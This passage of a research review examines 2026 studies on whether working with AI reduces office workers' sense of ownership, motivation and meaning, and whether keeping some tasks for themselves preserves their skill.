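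A larger survey had similar results. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) reports that, of 1,923 volunteers in Canada and the United States, six in ten said AI "did most of the thinking". Those who challenged its answers or added their own research felt more like the authors. This is only a correlation, and people who know a subject well may be more likely both to work this way and to feel that the result is their own.

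### Motivation after working with AI

People may put less effort into work that doesn't feel like their own. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), AI wrote better personal goals than people wrote for themselves, but people felt less ownership of the AI's goals and acted on them less. The gap in follow-through was 26%, and was widest among people with little confidence in their own abilities. A project plan or a set of annual targets is likewise of little use if nobody feels like carrying it out. Much office work doesn't depend on the author's sense of ownership in this way. For example, a client can use a tax return whether or not the accountant feels attached to it.

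People can find a task less meaningful just because they are told AI did part of it. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to judge three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told a random half that AI had written them and the rest that a human professional had. Those told AI wrote them found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations, and were 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, a relative drop of about 13%.

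This effect came mainly from the Dutch participants, and adding a slogan was optional and unpaid. It would probably be weaker among workers whose pay depends on contributing. Still, office staff who mostly review AI drafts may offer fewer of their own ideas.

Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, report much larger differences. Across three studies, they asked 651 people in the United States and Britain to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. People remembered feeling less authentic, or less like themselves, when they worked with AI. The difference ranged from 0.85 to 1.24 points on a seven-point scale. In the two studies that measured motivation, people also remembered being less interested in the work for its own sake when they used AI.

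But these people had decided when to use AI, and they may have kept it out of the projects they cared about most. Most of the works were unpaid. In the second study, the difference in motivation disappeared once Carson and colleagues accounted for how much effort people thought each work had taken. People may have been less absorbed in work that took less effort, whether or not they used AI.

Evidence from ordinary jobs is less worrying. Nikolova and colleagues cite Finnish research by Bryson and others that found no relationship between how intensively people use AI and their job satisfaction, though heavier users were slightly more engaged in their work. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT raised job satisfaction at first, but the effect was gone two weeks later. Workers may get used to both the relief of having help and the sense of distance from their work. A job also consists of many tasks,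 so feeling detached from a few reports need not change how someone feels about the whole job.

Job satisfaction may affect how people experience AI. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 408 people in which using AI reduced their sense of meaning and ownership, but less so among those who were highly satisfied with their jobs.

### Whether keeping a task protects skill, ownership or both

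The educator who writes every lesson plan gets regular practice and knows the plans are their own. Other ways of dividing the work may preserve only the practice or only the sense of ownership. A consultant who decides what a report should argue and lets AI draft it may feel that the report is theirs, but will get little practice at drafting. An engineer who solves a problem without Claude every Friday keeps practising, but this doesn't make the code AI writes on other days feel like their own.

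Workers' sense of ownership seems to depend most on who supplies the ideas and direction. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that people who are passive in the early creative stages can become less satisfied and produce worse work, and that stronger writers may suffer more from being left out. Fortune (2025) reports researchers' suggestion that AI outline a performance review and the manager tailor it, but a manager who cares about ownership might do better writing the outline and letting AI fill it in.

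Skill depends on practice, and the most useful practice may come from tasks workers would rather hand to AI. Tracking down a bug is tedious, but it taught Anthropic's engineers how their systems worked. If workers keep the tasks they enjoy or already do well, as the writers did, they may protect their professional identity but lose the knowledge they need to check the AI's work. To keep that knowledge, they would also have to do some of the tedious tasks themselves.

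None of these researchers randomly assigned workers to keep a task and then measured both ownership and unaided skill. The copy-and-paste experiment comes closest on ownership, since people who worked on their own ideas with AI felt about as much ownership as those who wrote alone. The only evidence on skill is the writers' own reports of how much effort they make. There is therefore better evidence that keeping some tasks preserves ownership than that it preserves skill, although it is hard to see how people could stay in practice without doing any of the work.

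Workers don't always get to choose which tasks they keep. One copywriter in the survey by Varanasi and colleagues had a contract with an agency that required AI for its formulaic material. The copywriter, who said using AI took some of the "spark" out of the process, had stopped putting the same energy into the work.
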